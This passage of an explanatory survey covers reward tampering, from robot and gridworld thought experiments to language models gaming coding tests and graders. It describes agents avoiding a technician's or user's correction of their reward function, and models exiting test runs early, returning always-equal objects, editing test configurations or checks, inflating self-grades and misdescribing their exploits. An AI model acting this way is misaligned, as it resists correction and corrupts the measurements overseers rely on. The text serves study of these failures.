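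If the third candidate, the change in the estimate, were the reward, a robot with a permanent maximum reading would eventually get no reward. The first covered step raises the estimate by 0.1, but the tenth raises it by only about 0.04, and once the estimate reaches 1, another reading of 1 doesn't change it. The change in the estimate is therefore better understood as an effect of the reward than as the reward itself. It still matters for the verdict, because it determines whether covering the camera will alter the robot's later behaviour. If the robot no longer learns, covering the camera doesn't make it more likely to do so again.

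A matched re-encoding leaves all three candidates unchanged, so we don't have to choose between them. But when the robot covers its camera, we have to specify which candidate we mean by "reward" before we can say whether it went up.

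## Keeping a goal the same when its representation changes

A robot whose goal is to get parts into the correct bin, and not just to get a high number from its reader, has to infer where the parts are from its observations. Its reward function can't take the world as input, so it has to take the robot's model of the world. But that model changes as the robot learns, so an unchanged reward function may start to reward something else.

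### Rewards computed from a model

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, explains the idea with an example about his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges they are reasonably happy. Their happiness is one of his motives, and he assesses it from his model of the house, not from his current observations.

Hibbard's agent computes utility in two steps. First, it looks for the program q that best explains its history h of actions and observations:

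model = the q that makes P(h | q) × ρ(q) as large as possible

P(h | q) is the probability that the program would produce this history. ρ(q) is the program's probability before any evidence, which halves with every extra bit of length, so the agent prefers short explanations. The program has internal states, which can stand for things the agent doesn't observe. The history usually leaves some doubt about these states, so the second step takes an average over every sequence z they might have gone through:

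u(h) = sum over all z of P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

For example, if the sorting robot's model gives a 90% chance that the last part is in the correct bin, and utility is 1 for the correct bin and 0 for the wrong one, the utility is 0.9.

Hibbard uses a small example to show why such an agent would leave the delusion box alone. A variable in the environment, either true or false, keeps its value for four steps and is then set randomly. The agent gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts the next value. If it observes the variable, it is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, for an average of (3 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. If it overwrites its observations, it loses track of the variable and averages 0.5, so it has a reason not to overwrite them. Hibbard notes that this reason disappears in a fully predictable environment, because an agent with an accurate model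 can predict the variable without observing it. He argues from two examples and doesn't prove a general result.

The approach needs an accurate model. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard imagines mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting himself while trying to dry his hair.

The approach also needs a model that contains whatever the designer cares about. The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so the function starts out as a specification, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". The agent must then find parts of its model that match "John Smith" and "healthy". If it can't, it fails or keeps learning in case a match appears later. Hibbard thinks designers know enough about the physical world to write specifications that the agent will be able to match, but he admits that the approach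 won't work in arbitrary environments.

The agent may have to repeat this matching as it learns. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), which restates the approach, points out that the utility function must depend on the agent's entire history because the model does. New evidence can therefore change the utility of something that happened long ago. If the robot discovers that its lens was smeared all last week, its estimate of how many parts it sorted correctly may fall, even though its specification hasn't changed.

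### The same belief in two codes

Learning can also change how a model stores a belief without changing the belief. Everitt and colleagues describe two predictive models that are both 90% confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One stores this belief as (0.9, 0.1) and the other as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that takes these numbers as input would encourage opposite behaviour under the two models, although nothing in the environment has changed.

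In the sorting robot, let state 1 mean that the part is in the correct bin and state 2 that it is in the wrong one. Suppose the reward function multiplies each number in the belief state by a weight and adds the results:

reward = w₁ × b₁ + w₂ × b₂

| | Belief state | Weights | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, old function | (0.9, 0.1) | (1, 0) | 0.9 |
| New model, old function | (0.1, 0.9) | (1, 0) | 0.1 |
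| New model, edited function | (0.1, 0.9) | (0, 1) | 0.9 |

If nobody edits the reward function, it starts to reward parts in the wrong bin. Changing its weights to (0, 1) keeps it rewarding the same thing as before. The model is the writer here and the reward function is the reader, so the edited pair passes the writer-reader test. An auditor who checked only whether the reward function's code had changed would get both cases wrong.

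New weights are not always enough. Suppose the new model stores the single number ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2, instead of two probabilities. No pair of weights can recover the original probability at every level of confidence. The edited function would need a different formula, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is the stored number.

In these examples we know how both models store their beliefs. But a belief state can also be the internal state that a recurrent neural network carries from one step to the next. The numbers in that state have no labels, and further training can change what they encode. Everitt and colleagues warn that if the reward function decodes some belief states incorrectly, the agent may be able to exploit the error by entering those states.

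A misinterpretation is easier to catch if the agent also receives a reward from outside. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes a system for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of unfamiliar interactive games. The system writes a program that predicts the reward for each move from its own learned description of the game. For games that only reward completion, the program has the form

predicted reward = r⁰ + (r⁺ − r⁰) × G

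Here r⁰ is the ordinary reward, r⁺ is the reward for completion, and G is 1 if the move achieves what the system currently takes to be the goal and 0 otherwise. The system compares its predictions with what it observes, so a reward program that no longer fits the description will make errors that show up during play. Hibbard's agent can't make this check because it has no outside reward to compare against.

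### Concepts that split, merge or disappear

Swapping two numbers leaves both concepts unchanged, but learning can also change the concepts themselves. If a model merges two states with different rewards, the difference between those rewards is lost, as it was when the wire stored scratched parts and failures as the same voltage.

When a concept splits in two, letting both halves keep the old value can go wrong. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. People once defined death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart always went along with permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and restart it. A police AI with the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for causing multiple deaths. Franklin and colleagues call it *model splintering* when the features that a concept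 relied on no longer occur together, and *value splintering* when that concept is part of a goal. The agent can cause this itself by gaining new abilities. An AI that tries to lower carbon dioxide as measured by a network of sensors has a workable goal until it learns how to interfere with the sensors.

A concept can also disappear from an agent's model. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep part of a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model with no atoms as basic objects, its goal refers to something the model doesn't contain. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*, where an ontology is the set of states or things that a model treats as existing.

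An agent can avoid such crises if its goal refers only to its inputs, such as the number in a reward channel, because the possible inputs stay the same whatever model it adopts. De Blanc rejects this solution because the number is only a proxy for the changes that designers want, and the agent may manipulate it. A goal about the world avoids giving the agent a reason to seize the signal, but it needs a new translation whenever the model changes.

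### De Blanc's corridor

De Blanc's method translates a utility function automatically from an old model to a new one. Both models have a finite number of hidden states. For each action, a table gives the probability of moving from each state to every other, and another table gives the probability of each observation in each state. The method then works as follows:

1. Choose a translation f that gives each new state a probability of corresponding to each old state, and a translation g that does the same in the other direction.
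2. Take a state in the new model, translate it into the old model with f, carry out an action there, and translate the result back with g. Compare the result with the new model's own prediction.
3. Do the same starting from the old model, and compare the observations that the two models predict.
4. Add up all the mismatches, and adjust f and g to make the total as small as possible.
5. Give each new state the average utility of the old states it corresponds to, weighted by f.

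To measure a mismatch, de Blanc uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if two probability distributions are identical and grows as the second becomes a worse approximation of the first:

D(P ‖ Q) = sum over all x of P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

The agent in his example believes that it is in a corridor with four squares. It can step left or right, it sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program started from random translations and improved them in small steps. The best of ten runs gave this result:

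| New square | Old square it corresponds to | New utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 |

The agent still goes to the right end, which agrees with most people's intuition.

The translation is imperfect. In the new model, an agent that steps left from the right end always lands on new square 4. In the old model, the same step leads from old square 4 to old square 3, which g translates back to new square 4 with a probability of only 0.715. This one prediction adds ln(1 / 0.715), or about 0.34, to the total mismatch. No choice of f and g could remove all the mismatches, because walking from one end to the other takes three steps in the old model and four in the new one.

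Suppose the agent's goal had instead been to stand on the third of the four squares. With the same f, new square 4 gets a utility of 1 and the middle square gets about 0.5, so the agent would stand next to the right end. This is correct if the designer wanted it near that end, but wrong if the designer wanted it on the third square from the left, in front of a particular door. The method can't take the designer's reason into account because de Blanc requires the translation to depend only on the structure of the models and not on how anyone has labelled the states.

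Sometimes the structure doesn't favour one translation over another. Suppose a sealed box contains either a diamond or a piece of glass, and the agent can never find out which. The two states produce the same observations and respond the same way to every action, so a translation that swaps them has the same total mismatch as one that doesn't. An agent that was 90% sure the box held a diamond could end up valuing the box as if it were 90% sure it held glass.

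De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It also assumes the agent keeps the same sensors and possible actions. He leaves continuous models and changes in the length of a time step to others.

### One concept, several successors

Armstrong, who proposed the barometer definition of wireheading, has worked on the same problem under the name *concept extrapolation*, which means extending a concept to situations where its old definition breaks down. In the podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* on AXRP, he places these situations on a continuum, from the question of whether a repainted car is still a car to a complete change of ontology.

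Armstrong's formal version resembles de Blanc's. A model consists of features, such as the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, and a probability distribution over their values. To compare two models, we translate between their features and check whether the distributions agree. If a model of bouncing atoms gives exactly the same distribution as the old gas law for pressure, volume and temperature, it only adds detail. Usually the distributions differ slightly, which means the new model has also exposed errors in the old one.

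Armstrong thinks a concept sometimes has one clear successor, as mass does in relativity, and sometimes several. For example, the old idea of temperature has led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how hot or cold people feel. When there are several successors, he wants the agent to produce several candidates for what its goal could now mean, whereas de Blanc looks for a single best translation.

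Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested this in a platform game of the same name. An agent starts at the left of each level and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end, so "get the coin" and "get to the right end" always earned the same reward. The experimenters then put the coin in random places and gave the agents no further rewards. They tested each agent on 50,000 levels:

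| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Agent that maximised the average of two candidate goals | 65.42% |
| Agent that pursued the candidate a person chose | 71.70% |

The standard agent did little better than one that moved right at random. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. The other two agents first explored 50 of the new levels without reward. An algorithm called ACE then compared what they had seen with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training, and produced two candidate reward functions, one for each goal. A person could choose the correct reward function by looking at one typical image for each.

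The choice between two images provides one bit of information that the training rewards could not, because they fitted both goals equally well. The method reduces the designer's work from writing a new reward function to choosing between candidates, but it can't help if none of them is what the designer wanted. The result comes from a single game, and the paper describes ACE, a proprietary algorithm, only in outline.

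A harder case is an agent trained on videos of happy people, which could decide that its goal is to produce more such videos. Armstrong concedes in the interview that this interpretation always fits the training data best. He thinks the next simplest interpretation is about actual people being happy, so a designer who ruled out the first would get something close to what they wanted. But he says he hasn't proved this, and that no theory shows whether concept extrapolation must succeed or fail in general.

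### Which agents would edit the function correctly

If a translation exists and the robot can edit its own reward function, whether it makes the right edit depends on how it compares futures. Suppose the robot is about to adopt the model that stores its beliefs the other way round. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume it is always certain where a part has landed and gets seven parts out of ten into whichever bin it aims for.

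The agent will aim for the wrong bin if it leaves the weights at (1, 0), and for the correct one if it changes them to (0, 1). It could also change them to (1, 1). The two numbers in a belief state always add up to 1, so it would then get a reward of 1 at every step and might stop sorting.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, define three types of agent that would compare these options differently. A *hedonistic* agent judges each future by the utility function it will have at that time. A *realistic* agent judges it by its present function and takes into account that a different function will make it act differently. An *ignorant* agent also uses its present function, but predicts the future as if it will go on acting as it does now. The paper doesn't discuss recoded beliefs, but applying its definitions to the robot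 gives these totals for ten steps:

| New weights | Hedonistic | Realistic | Ignorant |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), unchanged | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| (0, 1), matched to the new model | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| (1, 1), always pays 1 | 10 | 0 | 7 |

The hedonistic robot chooses (1, 1), and without that option it would be indifferent between sorting parts correctly and incorrectly. The realistic robot makes the edit that preserves its goal. The ignorant robot has no preference among the three options.

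Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove corresponding results for agents that can replace their utility function at any time. Their example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface that lets it set its utility to 1 whatever happens. A hedonistic agent would use the bug, because no other plan can have a higher value. A realistic agent would foresee that it would have no reason to win at chess after using the bug, so it would leave its utility function unchanged.

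Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* describes an earlier design similar to the realistic approach, a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has found a proof that the rewrite is useful according to its utility function. Hibbard proved that an agent which judges its options by its present utility function will never replace that function, provided that it only modifies itself for a strict improvement. The 2016 proof by Everitt and colleagues doesn't need this condition. A realistic agent may rewrite itself when doing so makes no difference, but its new version will still act optimally according to the original function. The proof does assume that self-modifications have no direct effect on what the agent observes or on its utility.

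Judging by the present reward function creates a difficulty when the agent's model changes. If a robot can't edit its reward function and knows that a new model would reverse the meaning of its beliefs, it has a reason to keep the old model and stop learning. Everitt and colleagues (2021) accept that such an agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model, but note that it could instead preserve its goal by updating the reward function together with the model.

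An agent that judged futures by its later model would have the opposite problem. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of designs for agents that have little effect on their surroundings, points out that an agent could alter its world model so that it "believes" it is having little effect. The sorting robot could likewise adopt a model that always reports parts in the correct bin. Hibbard's agent avoids this because it chooses the model that best explains its past observations, rather than looking ahead to the utility a model would bring.

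### Planning for one's own changes

An agent that always uses its current reward function can contradict itself when the function changes. In the gridworld, for example, it might push rocks into the goal area and later push them out again to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this *time-inconsistency* and distinguish agents that consider it when they plan from agents that ignore it. At step k, both kinds try to maximise

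R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₖ)

A standard agent's formula would have the later parameters Θₖ₊₁, Θₖ₊₂ and so on in place of Θₖ.

The two kinds differ in how they predict the later states S. An agent that considers time-inconsistency predicts that its later reward functions will guide its later actions, so it tries to keep those functions the same. In the gridworld, where its first reward function mistakenly favours rocks, it avoids the user, who would correct the function, and gathers rocks. An agent that ignores time-inconsistency plans as if its present reward function will guide all its later actions. It therefore has no reason to avoid the user, so it walks past, the user corrects its reward function, and it gathers diamonds.

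These results depend on assumptions about the implemented reward function. Both kinds of agent need the first two, and the third matters only to an agent that considers time-inconsistency:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The function affects the world only through the agent's actions | Others can read the function, so the agent changes it to convince them that it will cooperate |
| The function rewards states of the world, not which reward function is in place later | The agent gets a reward for having a particular function |
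| The function gives no information about how the world will develop | The agent changes its function to see how the user reacts |

Everitt and colleagues say that these assumptions may not fully hold in many settings.

Neither kind of agent is better for every purpose. The 2021 agent that ignores time-inconsistency closely resembles the ignorant agent of 2016. The 2016 paper warns that such an agent might damage its own circuits because it doesn't foresee how this would affect its behaviour, while the 2021 paper presents the same indifference as an advantage because the agent doesn't resist correction. But an agent that doesn't protect its reward function from the user doesn't protect it from accidents either. It would also have no reason to update its weights when its model changed, so its designers would have to update them or build in a routine that did.

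Designers may end up with one kind of agent without choosing it. Everitt and colleagues cite earlier analyses suggesting that Q-learning may naturally ignore time-inconsistency, while some variants of SARSA, a similar method, may consider it. Q-learning updates its estimates as if the agent will take the best action next. SARSA uses the action the agent actually takes, so a change that affects the agent's later actions also affects the estimates.

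### Judging a change by the present reward function

The realistic robot's choice suggests a test for tampering. We could use the robot's reward function and model from before a change to score what it does afterward, and call the change tampering if the score falls. The switch to (0, 1) would pass because it keeps the score at 7, but the switch to (1, 1) would fail because it reduces the score to 0. The test also matches how people think about some changes to themselves. Hibbard writes that he doesn't become a meth addict because his model predicts that addiction would alter his motives and harm the health and relationships he cares about now.

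But the test fails if the present reward function is wrong. Suppose a programmer mixed up the bins, so the robot is rewarded for putting metal in the plastic bin, and a technician comes to correct the mistake. If the robot avoids the technician, it will keep putting seven parts out of ten in the wrong bin, which scores 7 by its present function. If it accepts the correction, it will put seven parts in the correct bin and three in the wrong one, which scores only 3 by that same function. The test would therefore classify the technician's legitimate correction as tampering and the robot's escape as acceptable.

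The table compares the test with a verdict based on the designer's conditions. It assumes that the designer allows user corrections and edits that match a new model, and forbids the other changes:

| What happens | Score by the present function | Tampering by the designer's conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot matches its weights to a new model | Stays the same | No |
| The robot sets its weights to (1, 1) | Falls | Yes |
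| A technician corrects a mistaken reward function | Falls | No |
| The robot avoids this correction | Stays the same | Yes |
| The robot holds a picture over its camera, and its reward function takes images as input | Rises | Yes |

Only the first two results agree with the designer's conditions. The last one doesn't, because the function scores the picture as a correctly sorted part. Everitt, Filan and colleagues mention this limit of their result. A realistic chess program won't change its utility function, but their proof doesn't rule out that it will alter the chessboard program to report wins.

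Splintered concepts cause further errors. Under the old definition of death, in which a person dies when the heart stops, switching to brain death looks like a change for the worse, because more operations that stop the heart would go ahead. An AI that judged the switch by its present function would reject an update its designers wanted. The test also needs a fixed starting point. Once the robot has set its weights to (1, 1), its present function scores every future the same, so the test would not reject any later change.

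The test therefore measures whether a change preserves the agent's existing goal, which is useful after a change of model. It can't show whether the agent should have had that goal.

Everitt and colleagues discuss agents that could welcome a correction because they don't treat their current reward function as final. A *direct learning* agent tries to maximise the intended reward function, which it doesn't know, and treats what the user tells it as evidence. In the gridworld, if it knows the user is reliable, it goes to the user as soon as it can. Another agent pursues the reward function the user would have given it if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, such as going to the user and staying there. This agent gains nothing by influencing the user, because its actual behaviour doesn't change what would have happened under the safe policy.

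Both designs leave the agent with a reason to seek information, and Everitt and colleagues worry that an agent might forcefully interrogate its user. Direct learning also requires the designer to specify, for each reward function the user might intend, how likely the user is to say each thing. The agent can't learn these probabilities from experience because it never observes the intended rewards. If the designer gets them wrong, the agent may treat a genuine correction as uninformative and carry on as before.

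## Language models that alter how they are graded

A large language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text. Developers often train one further by reinforcement learning, in which the model's answer is its action and a grader scores the answer to produce the reward. For a programming task, the grader is usually a set of tests that run the model's program and compare its results with the expected ones. For an essay, the grader may be a second language model with a list of criteria. In some methods the model grades itself.

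To change its own reward, the sorting robot would have to reach its wiring with its gripper, whereas a coding model may only need to write code, because the tests often run that code on the same computer that produces the grade.

### From gaming to rewriting the reward function

Denison and colleagues reported an early case in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained language models on a curriculum of environments that became progressively easier to game. In environments outside the curriculum, the models sometimes rewrote their own reward functions without being trained to. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues put the rate below 1% and add that the behaviour persisted after retraining against gaming and after harmlessness training.

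The experiment shows that a model taught gaming through a curriculum can go on to tampering, in this case by rewriting its reward function. It does not show how readily a model would do so elsewhere. Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence from this experiment as only "weakly plausible", partly because ordinary training may never take a model through such a curriculum.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published a study in which they told a model about ways to cheat tests, either in its instructions or in documents it read during earlier training. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments from the company's production training, where those methods worked. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) summarises the results: a model that learned to cheat could go on to behave badly in other ways, and in some evaluations it acted in ways that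 resembled sabotage or pretended to share its developers' aims.

### Three ways to pass without solving the problem

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) at Meta repeated this set-up with four openly available models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the models on 1,461 difficult programming problems and kept another 163 for testing. A standard testing tool ran each program and reported whether it passed. The models could exploit this tool in three ways, each affecting a different step of the reward process.

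A changed test configuration is the simplest case to classify. The model submits an extra file that makes the tool report failed tests as passed. The tests still run and find the mistake, but the training program receives a 1 where the tests produced a 0. REALab measured the same kind of gap between the reward written and the reward read. This can't be a re-encoding, because passes and failures are now reported identically.

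The early exit also interferes with the report. When a test run ends, the testing tool leaves a status code that indicates to other programs whether the run succeeded, and this code serves as the reward register. Normally the tool sets the code after counting the failures. With this exploit, the submitted program stops the run first and leaves the code for success. The training program reads the code correctly, but the submitted program has set it instead of the testing tool. A check that compares the computed reward with the received reward would have no computed reward to use, since the tests never finished.

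The always-equal object is harder to classify. The submitted program returns an object that counts as equal to anything, so it matches the right answer when the test compares the two. Nobody has altered the test, and it runs to the end. But in the language these models used, an object can include its own rule for what it equals, and the test relies on that rule, so the model has supplied part of its own grader. An engineer could reveal this by replacing the right answer in the test with a wrong one, because the object would still pass.

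This resembles the picture of a diamond on the camera lens. The test works as written, but its input no longer depends on whether the problem has been solved. This is input tampering if the designer's conditions include a genuine comparison. Someone who counted only the text of the test as the reward process would call it gaming.

| What the model does | Link that changes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
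| Writes the expected answers for known tests into its program | None | Gaming |
| Returns an always-equal object | The comparison that feeds the test its result | Input tampering, or gaming if only the test's text counts |
| Ends the test run early | The writer of the status code | Tampering |
| Changes the test configuration | The report from the tests to the training program | Tampering |

Hu and colleagues also built a strict grader, which they kept out of training. It runs the program in a separate process without the testing tool, converts the program's answer to text and compares it with the expected text. Each exploit fails under this grader. An early exit returns no answer, which counts as a failure. The always-equal object loses its special rule when it is converted to text. The configuration file has no effect because the strict grader never loads it. The repairs act on the same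 links as the exploits, which supports classifying the exploits by link.

They counted a submission as a confirmed hack only if three things were true:

exploit found in the code, and ordinary grade = 1, and strict grade = 0

The first condition isn't enough on its own, because the code for an exploit may never run. The two grades aren't enough on their own either, because the strict grader may reject a program for unrelated reasons. But the rule leaves out a model that changes the configuration and also solves the problem, since both graders would pass its program. The exploit wouldn't have improved the model's grade, but if the designer had forbidden changes to the configuration, the model would still have tampered, like a robot that made a forbidden but harmless swap of its voltages.

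All four models learned to exploit the ordinary grader, even when their instructions during reinforcement learning didn't mention cheating. Two mostly used the early exit, and the larger of the two Qwen models mostly changed the configuration. Instructions that described the exploits and forbade them delayed and reduced the cheating but didn't prevent it.

### Changing the check or changing the problem

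Models that cheat at the same rate may have changed different things. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses an arithmetic game in which a model must combine numbers to reach a target. One file contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the model's expression. A second file contains the program that checks the expression, and the model can edit both files.

For example, suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 7 and the target is 22. The right answer is 3 × 5 + 7. A model that can't find it could make the check accept everything. Or it could submit 3 + 5 + 7 and change the target to 15. These are the rewards each expression would get:

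| | 3 × 5 + 7 | 3 + 5 + 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Files as given | 1 | 0 |
| Check accepts everything | 1 | 1 |
| Target changed to 15 | 0 | 1 |

The second row matches the pattern of the robot whose reader always returned 1, and the third matches that of the robot whose reader alone swapped its voltages. Neither is a re-encoding of the original reward. Accepting everything alters the implemented reward function, while changing the target only gives that function a false input, so the check still works and would reject an expression that came to 16. Banning edits to the first file wouldn't help because the model has to put its answer there, so the designer would have to specify which lines the model must not edit.

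Khalifa and colleagues calculated a true reward from the original problem but never used it in training. A model with 7 billion parameters cheated on 96.3% of problems, almost always by rewriting the check. A model with 3 billion cheated on 60.7%, always by changing the target. Protecting the check would have blocked nearly all of the larger model's cheating but none of the smaller model's.

The larger model had first learned from 15,599 worked examples by another model, about 1.2% of which contained cheating. The experimenters had kept every example that passed the check, a common practice, so the cheating examples stayed in. The smaller model had seen no such examples and found its method of cheating during reinforcement learning. Of the eight models that went straight to reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat.

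Developers can usually deny a model access to its tests, as *From Rebound to Remedy* notes about its own experiment, but they don't always do so from the start. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a system for training coding agents, lists faults its developers found before they added defences. Agents edited test files at rates ranging from 2.4% to 19.4%. The system now withholds the tests until grading and undoes any edits to them. Editing a test is tampering when the conditions for grading forbid it, but it can otherwise be legitimate, because a programmer who changes how a program behaves often has to update its tests too.

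Agents also looked through the record of past changes to the code in 4.6% to 20.5% of cases. If an agent finds the finished solution there and copies it, the program works and passes the tests, but the agent has gamed a task that was supposed to require its own solution. In another 2.5% of cases, the grader inserted the reference solution before running the tests, so the reward didn't depend on what the agent had done. This has the same effect as a grader that accepts everything, but it isn't tampering because the agent didn't cause it.

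With other graders, a model has nothing to edit. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) distinguishes interfering with a grader from satisfying an intact one while avoiding the reasoning it was meant to test. For instance, a model might list individual cases when the task calls for a general rule. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used language models as judges and deliberately biased them, for example towards answers that praise themselves. The biased judge's reward kept rising while an unbiased measure fell or levelled off. This is gaming, because the judge hadn't changed and would have given the same answer the same score before training. A human judge might be different, because enough flattery could change the person's standards.

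### Giving the exploit another name

In the Meta experiment, the reasoning that models wrote before answering often left out the exploit in the submitted code or presented it as legitimate. This happened in about 30% of confirmed hacks by the two Qwen models and nearly all of those by the other two. When Hu and colleagues questioned one Qwen model, it could still identify the exploits as reward hacking, but it described its own use of them as *preventing* reward hacking. This relabelling does not change the grade that the failed program gets.

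How training instructions describe cheating can still affect what else a model learns. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 103 programming problems whose tests contained wrong answers, so the model could pass only by cheating. It learned to cheat nearly every time. They then tested its behaviour elsewhere, including whether it would frame a colleague or use blackmail to stop a monitoring system. In five training runs, its average misalignment score was between 0.25 and 0.36. When the training instructions called the cheating acceptable, the score stayed close to that of models that had never learned to cheat.

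The exploits and their rewards were the same in both versions. But unlike the sorting robot's notes, a language model's instructions are part of its input, so they affect what the training reinforces. The result isn't settled, because Golechha and colleagues ran a similar experiment and found no measurable benefit from such instructions in the models they tested.

Jose and Stastny also tried applying the label before reinforcement learning, by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than without the documents. A model's approval of an exploit therefore doesn't show how learning the exploit will affect it.

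Permission also affects whether an exploit counts as tampering. If a designer sincerely allows any way of passing the tests, an early exit stays within the designer's conditions, even though it prevents the tests from measuring anything.

### When the grade is the reward

In self-grading, the designer gives the model direct control of the register. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, by Africa and Ting, proves when an ideal agent would exploit such control. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the proof has three conditions:

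- Manipulating the measurement always brings an expected reward of 1.
- Honest work brings an expected reward of at most r, which is less than 1.
- The agent can manipulate the measurement in every state.

With a discount factor γ, an agent that always manipulates collects 1 + γ + γ² + …, which adds up to 1 / (1 − γ). An agent that works honestly for one step and then does as well as possible gets at most r + γ / (1 − γ). The difference is

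1 / (1 − γ) − r − γ / (1 − γ) = 1 − r

This is always positive, so the best policy never does honest work. A robot that averages 0.7 by sorting loses at least 0.3 in reward with each honest step. The first condition is strong, though, and Metoyer's reset button, for example, didn't satisfy it.

Africa and Ting then trained two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks. The models had to decide whether film reviews were positive, solve single-digit arithmetic problems, and summarise news articles in one sentence. The summaries were scored by how much their wording overlapped with a reference summary. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and used one of three arrangements:

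| Arrangement | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | The external score |
| Honest | Yes | The external score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The honest and selfgrade arrangements used the same instructions and differed only in whether the grade set the reward. When Llama wrote summaries in the selfgrade arrangement, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its external score stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control arrangement.

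Grade inflation is the average self-grade minus the average external score. For summaries, it reached about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and 0.55 when it didn't, so control of the reward accounts for roughly 0.37. When the models judged reviews, inflation was about 0.20 in the selfgrade arrangement and zero or less in the honest one. Models that inflated their grades sometimes still did the task, and Mistral got about 75% of the arithmetic right. The experiment tested only two fairly small models and a very simple manipulation, writing down a higher number.

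*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar problem in a longer experiment with self-evaluation. The model's accuracy first improved and then collapsed while its reward kept rising, because it had learned to write wrong solutions that the evaluator approved. A partial remedy was to give the evaluator the true answers for 1% of the questions, which prevented the collapse.

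### Has a generous grader changed the code?

A model that gives itself 0.9 for a poor summary might only be using a different scale. Suppose three summaries have true scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3:

| Way of grading | Grades | Average inflation | Can a reader recover the true scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0 | Yes |
| Generous but consistent | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.7 | Yes, by subtracting 0.7 |
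| Always the top grade | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.8 | No |

The generous scale would be a matched re-encoding if the training program subtracted 0.7 from every grade before using it. In the experiment, the program used the grades as they were, so any generosity changed the reward. The change might have done little harm at first, because the training method compares each reward with a running average of recent rewards, and a constant amount added to every grade would soon cancel out.

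But a generous scale wouldn't last under this kind of training. The model chooses the grade as well as the summary, and an above-average reward makes both choices more likely. If it gave the worst summary a 1.0 instead of a 0.8, the update would reinforce that grade. The grades would drift up to the maximum, where they no longer distinguish good summaries from bad ones. An average of 0.95 is close to this point, since at most one grade in ten can then be 0.5 or lower. The selfgrade models had corrupted their reward, because no translation of the grades could recover the lost differences between summaries.

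The inflation of 0.55 in the honest arrangement is harder to interpret. Africa and Ting call it overconfidence, but a model that graded summaries sensibly by some other standard would also appear to inflate its grades, because even a good summary rarely shares most of its words with the reference. Average inflation can't separate the two explanations, as the small difference between 0.7 and 0.8 in the table shows. Knowing whether better summaries received higher grades would help.

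In that arrangement, the reward ignored the grade, so a model that redefined "good" would change only the label on its work, not its reward. A person who relied on the grades could still be misled, like the technician with the display. Africa and Ting warn that more capable models might inflate their grades to mislead people, for instance to influence decisions about whether to deploy them.

### Scores that train nothing

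A grade is a reward only if a learning update uses it. Most test scores a model gets in deployment aren't rewards, because they don't change its weights. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore separates reward hacking, which models learn in training, from specification gaming in deployment. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) mentions tests by the evaluation organisation METR in which models manipulated the timer that measured their performance. A model that does this in an evaluation has tampered with a measurement, but it hasn't changed its reward unless developers later train it on the result.

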